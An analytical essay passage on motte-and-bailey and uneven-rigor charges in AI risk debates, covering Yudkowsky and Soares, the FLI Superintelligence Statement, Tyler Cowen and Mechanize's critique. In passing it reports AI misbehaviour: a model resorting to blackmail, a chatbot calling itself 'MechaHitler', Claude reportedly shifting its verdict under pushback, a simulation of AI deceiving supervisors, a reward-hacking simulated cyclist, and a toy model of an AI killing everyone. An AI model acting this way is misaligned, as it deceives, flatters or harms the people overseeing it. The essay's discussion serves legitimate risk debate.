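The quotations in the thread do not establish the charge. Soares had tried to paraphrase Yudkowsky as being confident that there would be no "half-capable" period between today's shallow systems and dangerously purposeful ones. Yudkowsky said that his models allowed for "weird half-able AGIs affecting the Earth for an extended period" but didn't require them. The more confident version is Soares's, so Yudkowsky may simply have been correcting it. Nobody quoted him going back to the stronger version afterwards.

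Yudkowsky's economic argument is also separate from his technical one, not a weaker version of it. He thought AI companies would sell things like virtual companions because regulation and other obstacles make it hard to change how people build houses. The world might end before a company won its first big contract for an AI bricklayer. This could be true even if AI improved gradually, and AI could improve suddenly even in an economy with few such obstacles. Both arguments support the conclusion that economic figures may give little warning. Someone who moves from one to the other has changed the argument but kept the conclusion, like the opponent of gun restrictions who falls back on a right to own guns.

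A better complaint is that this combination of views is hard to test. One participant in a related discussion guessed that, on the fast view, AI's economic impact before takeoff could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion. He thought AI revenue had already grown enough to count as substantial evidence. Another replied that language models were not early forms of AGI at all, so the fast view implied nothing about their revenue, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. That defense is fair, but it also means that supporters of the fast view cannot count low revenue as evidence for it.

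Christiano faced a similar accusation for writing that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from today. It comes sooner only relative to when superintelligence is within reach. Both statements can be true, and adding "before superintelligence" to Christiano's would have prevented the quarrel.

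### Possible doom and likely doom

Gross (2025), in *AI Doomerism in 1879*, pointed to a chapter by George Eliot in which a character fears that machines will learn to repair and reproduce themselves and then replace humanity. A commenter whom others called Matthew saw this as a problem for people who now predict doom, because if a Victorian novelist could anticipate their main arguments, those arguments cannot depend much on the details of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems.

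In the same thread, he alleged a motte-and-bailey. The motte was that advanced AI could be dangerous, which he accepted and compared with similar claims about aliens or human cloning. The bailey was that "doom is likely rather than merely possible", and he wanted much stronger evidence for it.

These are different claims, but he had not named anyone who switched between them. When another participant asked which people or public statements he had in mind, he pointed to the announcement for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts without hedging that everyone will die. This shows that Yudkowsky and Soares make the bold claim, but not that they retreat from it under pressure, and they wrote a whole book to defend it.

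The participant who had asked for names did not believe the bold claim. That person thought that, based on arguments someone in the nineteenth century could follow, it was quite reasonable to put the chance of doom above 5% but unreasonable to put it above 50%. Matthew had been using "belief in AI doom" to mean thinking doom more likely than not, so the two had spent much of the exchange talking about different probabilities.

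The useful question in *AI Doomerism in 1879* was why people move from thinking doom is possible to thinking it is likely. In Matthew's example, if abstract reasoning supports an estimate of 5% and seeing modern deep learning raises it to 95%, then deep learning is the main source of the concern. It cannot be the main source for someone who was already at 95% before deep learning existed.

Another commenter replied that Matthew had confused the probability of doom with the probability of doom if AGI comes soon. Suppose someone has always put the chance of doom if AGI comes soon at 90%, but used to think AGI had only a 10% chance of coming soon. The chance of doom from an early AGI is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. If progress raises the chance of early AGI to 70%, the result becomes 63%, even though nothing about the inner workings of deep learning has made the person more worried. Matthew answered that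 people who always expected AGI eventually should not become more pessimistic just because it is coming earlier, unless they think the early route is more dangerous, which would be a claim about deep learning.

According to the most helpful explanation of the book's position, which came from someone else, Yudkowsky and Soares have long believed that a good outcome requires a detailed theory of how to give machines human values. They now think deep learning will produce superhuman abilities without that theory. A critic can dispute either the old, abstract premise or the one about current technology without deciding which is the "real" reason for the worry.

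In the discussion, Matthew said that readers were choosing the most foolish interpretation of his words, and several people told him that he was attacking a straw man. He then posted an answer from the AI model o3 that supported him. His opponent got the same verdict from Claude, but reported that it changed its answer as soon as he pushed back. One participant applied another rationalist label to Matthew's demand for evidence, calling it an "isolated demand for rigor" and arguing that no technical theory predicts that the companies' products will be safe either.

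A second version of this charge concerns the term "existential risk", which covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. *Levels of Doom* describes someone who mainly fears extinction but argues about existential risk. The broader claim is easier to defend because more outcomes would make it true.

The same post applies the label to optimists. A successionist, someone who welcomes superintelligence for its own sake even if it replaces or sidelines humanity, may speak in public about abundance and stability. The post doesn't name anyone on either side, so readers can't check the charge against anyone's statements. But a critic could ask such an optimist whether they would be satisfied if AI brought abundance and humans stayed in charge. An optimist who says yes is probably not a successionist.

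### From a worry to a remedy

Some charges concern the step from taking AI seriously to supporting a particular response. An Effective Altruism Forum commenter imagined a safety researcher, Alice, telling Bob that AGI will have a huge impact on the world. Bob agrees, thinking of racial discrimination and military uses. Alice then has him work on training AI systems with human feedback so that they do not pursue unintended goals. The commenter said Alice had tricked Bob and compared this to a motte-and-bailey. The motte is that AI will be a huge deal and people should influence it, and the bailey is that Bob should work on human feedback.

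The commenter then offered a description he thought was more accurate. Alice had answered "Why should I care about X?" and then "If I care about Y, what should I do?", without noticing that X and Y were different. Given Bob's reasons, he should perhaps have campaigned against military AI. The person defending the general pitch agreed that people who join because of a specific argument should work on the problem it describes, but still thought a general argument was a fine way to get people interested, provided that they afterwards thought carefully about what would go wrong. The commenter's second description was more useful than the motte-and-bailey label because Alice could learn from it what to fix.

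### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon among the signatories. FLI counted more than 15,000 signatures on the day of publication, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000.

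The policy analyst Dean Ball thought the signatories had agreed on much less than it seemed. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, by the LessWrong writer Raemon, quotes a tweet in which Ball told a supporter that "you and I both know" what the statement was leading up to. He meant a demand that global institutions hold a monopoly over the technology. Ball objected to creating "a false appearance of consensus" for this policy, which he considered radical and dangerous.

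As an accusation against FLI, this lacks evidence. Ball would need to show that the organizers advocate a global monopoly when nobody is challenging them, but the tweet relies on the phrase "you and I both know" and doesn't quote anyone doing so.

Ball also made an argument that did not depend on anyone's secret intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, summarizes this argument in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. According to Ball, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless the whole world coordinates. Coordination strong enough to prevent this would require a global body with almost unchecked power, which Ball thought would be worse. If he is right, the signatories have asked for something dangerous even if none of them wants a monopoly.

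Several people responded to this argument. The campaigner Simeon said that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralizing power. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, compared the statement to early calls to ban child labor, which people rightly made before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement. Scott Alexander defended vague statements of values because they let people learn how many others care before working out specific plans. He also asked why the arrangement Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing.

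Mowshowitz argues that people can oppose building superintelligence at the first opportunity without endorsing a global monopoly. He is right that signing does not commit someone to supporting a monopoly. But he does not describe an alternative to both, and Ball argues that no workable one exists.

Ball and the supporters disagreed about which version of the statement was the moderate one. Ball said he would have kept quiet if it had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition about proving safety first worried him because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who supposed that the drafters had included the condition as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would really have stayed silent about a permanent ban.

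The signatories' own descriptions are better evidence of a gap. In Asia Times, one signatory describes the statement as an unequivocal call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a married couple explain their decision and describe the statement as a call for a pause. These are different people, and they aren't responsible for each other's descriptions.

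FLI's press release is harder to excuse. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the version now on FLI's website, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. It also quotes Tegmark as saying that "experts want to ban it". Russell describes a weaker proposal than the one people signed, which would keep even a safe system illegal without broad scientific agreement and public support. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met those criteria.

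FLI selected both quotations, so it is responsible for the contradiction in a way that it is not for what signatories write elsewhere. But this is not a complete motte-and-bailey, because nothing in the release suggests that Russell was retreating from a bolder claim of his own, or that FLI uses his version only when criticized.

Hardin also quotes Tegmark as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll in the release found that 5% supported the current unregulated development of AI, and that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%. That would exaggerate the opposition to a race by including people who were unsure and people who wanted some regulation but did not mind a race.

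The press release also defines superintelligence more loosely than the statement does. It describes AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform them on "essentially all". A system that was better than everyone at two thirds of these tasks would meet only the first definition, so a prohibition based on the release would cover more systems.

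Critics have also attributed bold policies to people who never supported them. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mowshowitz did not sign it but was glad at the time that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong, because opponents have used the letter for years to claim that anyone who worries about advanced AI must have wanted that pause, though he says most such people did not.

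### When nobody switches claims

Raemon found Ball's concern reasonable and had a similar one about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He described the book's thesis as the motte and imagined two baileys. One was that Yudkowsky's way of thinking about the problem is exactly right. The other was that governments should create a huge regulatory apparatus, which would stifle technology and be too bureaucratic to solve the problem.

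This stretches the metaphor, because someone who retreats from a regulatory proposal to the book's thesis that everyone will otherwise die has not moved to a more modest claim. But Raemon has found a gap worth watching, since a reader can accept the thesis and still reject a particular regulator.

Raemon worried mainly about a "multi-stage" version in which nobody has to switch claims. In this version, MIRI's careful statements undergo hedge drift as they spread, and other people attach policies to them that MIRI never proposed. Raemon thinks MIRI usually chooses its words well but does so less reliably when people are rushed or upset. He also admits that he is often careless when arguing online and wants people to tell him when he adds to the problem.

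He advises anyone who promotes a simple statement to be clear about what the bailey is. He says that MIRI has done this fairly consistently, for example by saying openly that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centers, but that other groups have not always been so open. Many people will find MIRI's position alarming, but MIRI has not hidden what its policy could involve. A later example of this openness is the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, which gives anyone who thinks that is too long a specific proposal to argue against.

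Raemon insisted on clarity for a practical reason. He thinks the world is in serious danger and that no policy now under political discussion comes close to removing that danger. But he also thinks a solution will require a few dozen political and business leaders to do complicated things and to keep understanding why, so a campaign that won their support through confusion would fail when they had to act.

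One commenter disagreed and thought that mild motte-and-bailey was part of the wisest available strategy. On television, the commenter would say that a list of people the audience likes agree that nobody should build superintelligence, and then say that a rogue superintelligence might kill us all. The commenter thought it would usually be a mistake to use the audience's attention to explain that some of those people don't accept the second statement, but that it would probably be wrong to say outright that they all do.

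This tactic would still mislead people, even though omission is different from lying. The FLI statement's preamble mentions many concerns, including lost jobs, lost freedoms and extinction, so viewers can't tell from a retired admiral's signature whether he expects a rogue AI to kill anyone. The commenter wants them to infer that he does. A faith healer would misuse signatures in the same way by citing doctors who only signed a statement about comforting the dying.

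*Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, by the organizers of a similar statement, gives a better defense of brevity. It argues that a short sentence cannot contain every expert's qualifications and that the public will not read a long one. It asks people to sign even a flawed approximation of their view, as long as it contains nothing they think is false, and to publish their caveats separately. It also accepts that people have a good reason not to sign if the statement does not accurately capture their view.

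These rules protect the signatory more than the audience. The organizers point out that signing does not commit anyone to every possible ban, so people can later push for the kind they prefer. A politician who sees a thousand names may not know that. One commenter suggested asking researchers what they would be willing to sign before drafting anything, then revising the text until nobody had a major objection, as scientific bodies do. This takes longer, but the signatures would be better evidence of agreement.

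Another of Raemon's readers, who thought humanity was unlikely to die, said that a clear public argument should help Raemon if the danger is as great as he thinks, and should show him that he is wrong if it is not. That reason for clarity should appeal to both sides. A list of admired names next to a frightening sentence would be about equally persuasive whether or not the danger is that great.

### Gaps and motives

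None of these accusers documented the whole pattern, because they did not quote anyone returning to the bold claim after a challenge had passed. They mostly found two claims that people confuse, and sometimes found someone making the bold one. The charges were still useful when they identified a missing premise. Cooper's readers could see that they needed evidence about how well developers will control an AI's goals, and the person defending the general pitch for AI safety work agreed that Bob needed a different next step.

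A claim about motives is much harder to test. FLI's organizers would deny secretly wanting a global monopoly whether or not it was true. People could answer Ball's argument about enforcement, which would be just as strong if everyone at FLI had the best intentions. The commenter who recommended the television tactic gave direct evidence of a motive, but only of their own. Ball would need a similar admission from the people who wrote the statement.

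## Isolated demands for rigor: uneven standards of proof

### Heraclitus and the ox

Heraclitus reportedly said that nobody can step into the same river twice, because the river keeps changing. The philosopher John Perry imagined someone using this idea against him. Heraclitus has bought an ox, and another man claims an equal right to it, arguing that the ox has changed since the sale and so is no longer the one Heraclitus bought. Perry thought Heraclitus would quickly come up with a looser notion of identity, good enough to settle who owns what.

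In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, the 2014 Slate Star Codex essay that gave the label its name, Scott Alexander imagines Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, he says that identity doesn't exist, so the cattle can't be theirs. But when he deposits his takings at the bank, he expects the banker to recognize him later as the same man.

Alexander objects to how selectively Heraclitus uses the philosophy, not to the philosophy itself. Heraclitus takes it up only when he wants someone else's cows. A man who truly believed it could consistently give up his possessions and live as a holy madman, or keep his property while remembering that ownership has a weak philosophical basis.

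Another of Alexander's characters, an official called the Science Czar, is told that some economists have found that a minimum wage helps the economy. Their result passes the usual statistical test, which chance alone would pass one time in twenty. The Czar asks for a stricter test, which chance would pass only one time in a hundred. When their result passes that too, he objects that the study shows only a correlation and asks for a randomized trial. When they have run a trial on whole countries, he worries that other teams ran similar trials and never published them. Each objection is sound, but when someone reports a weak trend in the other direction from six restaurants in Ohio, the Czar declares the question closed.

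The Czar's objections alone don't show that he applies uneven standards, because a very careful scientist might have raised all of them. The evidence against him is the six restaurants. Alexander has no complaint about the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who doubts the mathematics behind IQ, because Shalizi is just as hard on everything else.

The charge is fair if it meets three conditions:

1. The accused applies a standard S to claim A.
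2. The accused accepts claim B without applying S to it.
3. A and B are alike in every respect that would justify the difference.

Alexander did not fully establish the second condition when he applied the idea to the journalist Matt Yglesias. Yglesias had opposed humanitarian air strikes because the money would do more good if governments spent it on preventing malaria. Alexander replied that no existing government program could pass this test, and that Yglesias would presumably never want to defund public broadcasting on the same grounds. That is a reasonable guess, but Alexander did not quote Yglesias on public broadcasting.

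An accuser can also be wrong about which standard someone applies. A reader of the essay wrote that Yudkowsky applies the scientific method to everything except his favorite interpretation of quantum mechanics. Others answered that his standard had always been Bayesian probability, which he regards as more accurate than the social practice of science, and that he applied it to physics too. If they were right, he was consistent, though he may still have been wrong about physics.

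### When unequal standards are fair

Most disputes are about the third condition, because people often have good reasons for asking more of one claim than of another.

One reason to demand stronger evidence for some claims is that they are less probable to begin with. In Bayesian terms, the odds on a claim after seeing some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone believes a claim only when it reaches 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. A claim that starts at 50% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. A claim that starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so it needs a ratio of 891, about a hundred times as large, even though the person applies the same rule to both. But this defense works only if people agree on the starting probabilities, and they disagree about those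 for claims about AI.

The consequences of error can also justify different standards of proof, though they affect what people should do more than what they should believe. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. For example, spending $1 million to prevent a $1 billion loss makes sense if the loss has more than a one in a thousand chance of happening. Similarly, the smell of gas is a good reason to evacuate a building, though people would want much better evidence before demolishing it or believing that it will explode.

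Who proposes to act also matters. Courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because it wants to act against the defendant. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) posted a summary of his views that puts the burden on people who fear AI. According to the summary, they need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state to prevent something far from certain. People who fear AI can answer that AI companies are also acting, and are imposing a risk on everyone else without asking.

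A reader of Astral Codex Ten called this kind of standoff "null hypothesis football". One side assumes there is no risk, and the other assumes there is. Each treats its view as the default until somebody disproves it, so neither has to offer evidence.

### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen had set out his position two months before the podcast in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded. He argued that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble without radical technological change, and that AI is about to end it. Nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea where they would lead, and he thought nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of AI either. He concluded that the right response to predictions of doom is "radical agnosticism", which treats every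 specific scenario as unlikely. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine.

He also argued that intelligent people talk themselves into alarm because it is easy to describe destruction but hard to describe how a transformed world would work. In his view, the longer people reason about an open future, the more pessimistic they become. He still supported alignment work and had funded some of it.

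Cowen expected readers to ask whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground is not an option, because the stable period is ending anyway. He saw no prospect of international cooperation and thought waiting might mean getting a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He concluded that "we should take the plunge" and at least get something for the upheaval, such as cheap intelligence and help with other existential risks.

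Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He reduced Cowen's argument to the claim that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine, and called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy". Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33%, so he too thought survival more likely than not, but he objected to Cowen's reasoning. He considered three arguments Cowen might have had in mind.

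One argument is that things very rarely kill humanity, so only strong evidence should move anyone from a low estimate. Alexander asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that it was safe just because the situation was radically uncertain. He also doubted that AI has a natural base rate. One person can say that none of the hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. Another can say that a dozen or so human ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species that wiped them out, which suggests a risk of about 100%. Rationalists call this exchange "reference class tennis", and Alexander said that Cowen had given no reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

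The second argument is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, perhaps a hundred, so its probability is about 1%. Alexander listed harmless reasons for the starship's visit, such as scientific research, missionary work, or buying uranium. By this method, the estimated danger falls each time someone thinks of another harmless reason. The method assumes, without support, that every item on the list is equally likely.

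The third is that people should treat anything unproven as having no chance of being true. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when doctors found no studies of whether the new coronavirus spread between people. They told the public that there was no evidence it did, though they also had no evidence that it didn't.

Alexander then asked Cowen for a probability. "Distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%, and he suspected the phrase let Cowen avoid dismissing the risk while still telling people not to worry. That was a fair request, but Alexander also said that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, which is wrong. Under this rule, someone totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, some people but not everyone, or nobody would give each outcome 50%. Those probabilities add up to 150%, even though only one of the outcomes can happen.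 A totally uncertain person can't settle on a number without first deciding how to divide up the possibilities, as Alexander had just pointed out about the starship.

Alexander's two-step summary also left out much of Cowen's case. Cowen's argument that stasis is ending anyway compares two courses of action and doesn't depend on AI being safe. Alexander hardly addressed it, except to joke that American society is superbly designed for strangling innovation.

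Cowen is more vulnerable to a charge of inconsistency. He said that nobody can foresee these futures, but in the same post he predicted that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad. This seems to be an isolated demand for rigor, since he applies the rule that nobody can predict the results of a radical technology to the prediction of doom but not to his own prediction of net benefit.

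Cowen could reply that A and B differ in a relevant way. "The good will outweigh the bad" is a broad claim that thousands of different futures would make true, while extinction is a specific event. Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* disputes this. Mowshowitz would accept Cowen's agnosticism about almost any earlier technology, but he thinks that once the most capable intelligence is no longer human, most outcomes are terrible, and that this holds even if many of the details are wrong. On this view, doom is the broader claim. The charge against Cowen therefore depends on whether catastrophe requires many things to happen or only one.

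One commenter on Mowshowitz's reply argued that consistent agnosticism about how safe AI is should make optimists more pessimistic and extreme pessimists more optimistic. Cowen faulted the responses of both optimists and pessimists, but he still forecast that the good would outweigh the bad.

### The request for a model

On the podcast in May 2023, Cowen made a more exact demand, for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world. He said that he had asked many well-informed people for one, and that in twenty years of discussion "there isn't a single model done". People who worry about pandemics or climate change have models that others can inspect and test against data. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted his remarks.

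Cowen's request for a model fits badly with his position in March that nobody can foresee where AI leads. If nobody can, a model of the process will not help, as one forum commenter said. The commenter thought any mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", a phrase made famous by the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Cowen had invoked in March against people who reason their way to predictions of doom. Cowen could answer that he wanted to see the assumptions, and that a model can display them even if it predicts nothing. But he had also asked for tests against data, which require predictions.

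Another commenter on *Tyler Cowen's challenge* thought nobody could meet that part of the request. Someone ten million years ago could have claimed that the descendants of chimpanzees might wipe out the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee, and there was no trend of rising sloth deaths to extrapolate. Anyone defending the claim would have had to tell a speculative story about the invention of weapons, which would have been roughly right.

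A commenter in the same discussion had a more promising idea. Many arguments for doom rely on AI improving itself, and the commenter compared two things that already do so in a sense. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines dig up materials for building more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, can also process its own code to make itself more efficient, but the gains soon become tiny. The two differ in how much each round of improvement adds to the next. The commenter offered $300 for a model of that relationship for AI, which would help both sides of the debate because the result could support either side's case.

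People did produce models. One forum commenter pointed to Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps leading to catastrophe. Another built a simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once they can deceive people better than people can supervise them. The second commenter said Cowen had seen the simulation and agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

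The most direct response was *A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk*, a blog post that adapts a standard model of a market. In it, each person starts with some goods, trades at market prices and tries to end up with the most satisfying bundle. One participant is a superintelligent AI, which chooses a number k before trading begins. If k = 0, it trades normally. If k = 1, it kills everyone else and takes their goods. Its budget is

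(1 − k) × (value of its own goods) + k × (value of everyone's goods).

If the AI owns goods worth 10 and everyone else owns goods worth 90, it can spend 10 if it trades peacefully and 100 if it kills everyone. The model assumes that the AI always prefers more of every good, so no peaceful outcome is better for it than k = 1.

The post admits that this feels almost like cheating, because the model assumes that the AI can kill everyone and uses up no resources in doing so. A commenter also noted that nobody in the model produces anything. If living people would go on making things the AI wants, killing them could leave it worse off. Still, people who disagree with the conclusion can see from the model which assumptions they can reject. The post then uses Cowen's words to ask the skeptics for their own models.

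The following table applies one strict standard, a published quantitative model with tested predictions, to three claims about AI.

| Claim | Published quantitative model | Tested predictions | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will cause catastrophe | Yes, for example Carlsmith's | Not of catastrophe | No |
| AI will be safe by default | Mostly guesses, such as Bentham's Bulldog's 70% | A trend so far, in weaker systems | No |
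| AI will greatly speed up growth | Yes, models from growth economics | Not of a large acceleration | No |

Someone who rejects only the first claim for failing this standard is making an isolated demand for rigor, unless they can point to a relevant difference. The third claim comes closest to meeting the standard, since economists can fit growth models to long records and check for small effects before large ones. Calculations of the risk of catastrophe are often only as good as the guesses that go into them. An economics paper on the probability of doom, co-written by Klaus Prettner and described in the newsletter Faster, Please!, calls the experts' figures "guesstimates".

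In Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen explains why productivity gains may come more slowly than many people expect, so it would be unfair to accuse him of accepting the third claim too easily. That accusation might better fit his prediction that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, which he supported with historical examples but no model.

Two years after the podcast, the AI 2027 team published a quantitative model of when powerful AI would arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) called titotal's critique of the model excellent. Cowen quoted passages from the critique, including the complaint that the team gave about a 40% probability to a curve that is certain to shoot to infinity within a couple of years. Cowen had asked for models so that people could examine their assumptions, and titotal did, although Cowen's praise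 may look like the Science Czar finding a new objection. The model was also only part of what Cowen had asked for, because it was about dates. Cowen would have moved the standard if he had said that no model could ever count.

### Evidence for "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett and colleagues, the co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, ask for evidence from real systems. Their November 2025 essay criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the book's main chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about a fictional company and almost no research on existing AI.

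They say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. They want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that it can be tested. They think Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make systems as capable as today's language models friendly, and afterwards said their theory had been compatible with this all along.

Some replies on the Effective Altruism Forum missed this concession. One commenter objected to Barnett and colleagues for insisting that only empirical evidence counts, a practice Yudkowsky had criticized years earlier as a form of "logical rudeness". Another argued that some dangerous behavior may not appear until AI is very capable, so if an argument shows that a future system would be dangerous, it is silly to answer that nobody has observed the danger yet. This is a good reply to someone who refuses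 to consider arguments, but the essay discusses the book's main theoretical argument, a comparison between AI training and evolution, and tries to refute it.

A stronger complaint is that the essay's test is very hard to pass. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behavior that they think support their theory, including a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-authors reply that these behaviors are rare and distinctly human, so they count against the idea that AI has alien motives. But companies train these models on human writing, so nearly anything the models do will resemble something a person has done. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that models behave in very strange ways when given bizarre inputs. The essay dismisses these cases because a superintelligence would probably not face such inputs. The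 main evidence that could still count is strange and harmful behavior that is common under ordinary conditions.

The essay makes a similar accusation against the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behavior is weak evidence of a model's real goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. The essay answers that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should suspect this without specific evidence. It seems unfair to count only bad behavior as evidence of a model's real goals.

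The difference can be legitimate, though. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model behaves well in 99% of conversations and a dangerous one, trained to seem nice, does so in 95%. One good conversation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, in favor of safety, while one bad conversation has a ratio of 0.05/0.01, or 5, in favor of danger. The same rule therefore makes bad behavior much more informative. A hundred independent good conversations would still multiply the odds of safety by about 60, but they may not be independent. A model that hides its goals in one conversation would probably hide them in the next, so the millions of pleasant conversations that the essay mentions could amount to far fewer separate tests. The coworker case is different because nobody trained the coworker to look harmless, and people already know that coworkers almost never poison each other.

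The essay's own forecast only partly meets the standard it sets. It predicts that developers will keep finding and fixing problems as AI gradually becomes powerful enough to resist control in some situations but not others. As evidence, it says that OpenAI made its models much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching what went wrong and patching it. This evidence comes from real systems, but they were too weak to put up serious resistance, and the dispute is about systems that could. For those, the essay also relies on analogies, such as genetically enhanced humans and Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. The essay doesn't say what result would show that this method had stopped working.

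A prediction also deserves less credit if people already knew what it predicts. One forum commenter made this point against admirers of Yudkowsky who say he foresaw how today's models would misbehave. In a 1998 paper, researchers had rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal without penalizing it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, collecting the reward each time it turned toward the goal. The point applies equally to Barnett and his co-authors, who already knew about the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 when they used it to support their view.

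Another participant in the thread, who argued against alarm, put the chance of any one person or AI gaining more power than everyone else combined within ten years at under 0.001%. He admitted this upper limit was a guess. A guess that low needs as much support as a guess of 90%, but he was at least willing to risk money on his views. Ordinary bets on doom don't work, because a pessimist who wins may be dead or have no use for money. He and a more worried participant therefore discussed a bet in which the skeptic would pay now and the other would repay much more in 2035 if the world was still normal. The skeptic calculated that stocks might grow by a factor of 1.92 by then. With a 75% chance of being repaid, he would need at least 2.56 times his stake to break even with stocks. A bet like this holds both sides to the same standard, because each loses something if wrong.

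### Asking developers to prove safety

Critics make the same charge against safety advocates. From the New World's *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns* accuses "AI Doomers" of trying to "impose their cultish beliefs on others by force of law". The underlying complaint is that advocates want to stop AI development because of essays and thought experiments but expect developers to prove their systems are safe.

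Some advocates do ask for something close to proof. The Superintelligence Statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Neither side meets that standard, because there is no broad consensus that superintelligence will be safe or that it will be catastrophic. The median expert surveyed in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

Advocates can defend the difference by pointing out that people can end an unnecessary delay but can't undo extinction. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can therefore ask developers for strong evidence of safety without being inconsistent. A fair calculation also has to include the drawbacks of stopping, such as medical advances that arrive too late for some patients and the powerful global body that Dean Ball thinks a ban would require. And the argument supports only precaution. To justify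 their estimate of more than 90%, MIRI's leaders need evidence that extinction is likely, not just that it would be terrible.

The post that presents the economics-style model suggests reducing the disagreement by having governments require AI companies to show that the goals they give their systems are safe. It argues that the requirement would be easy to meet if safe goals are easy to find, as optimists believe, and a serious obstacle only if they are hard to find. But a safe goal can still be hard to prove safe, just as a harmless drug can still need years of trials. The post also accepts that current language models are not best described as pursuing a fixed goal, so a company might have nothing suitable to submit. Advocates who make this demand should say in advance what evidence they would accept, because if they can't name any, they are asking for a ban.

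Smaller requests need less evidence. In summer 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models in a crisis. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz supports the bill and notes that it exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can switch off every copy of such a model, so its makers could not comply. Lawmakers may have good reasons for the exemption, but being unable to shut down a model doesn't make it less dangerous.

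People inside AI companies are now calling for caution too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Preparing to slow down is a much smaller step than stopping. Since many of the signatories are developers, critics can't easily describe this as a cult forcing its beliefs on developers.

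### The Hugging Face attack

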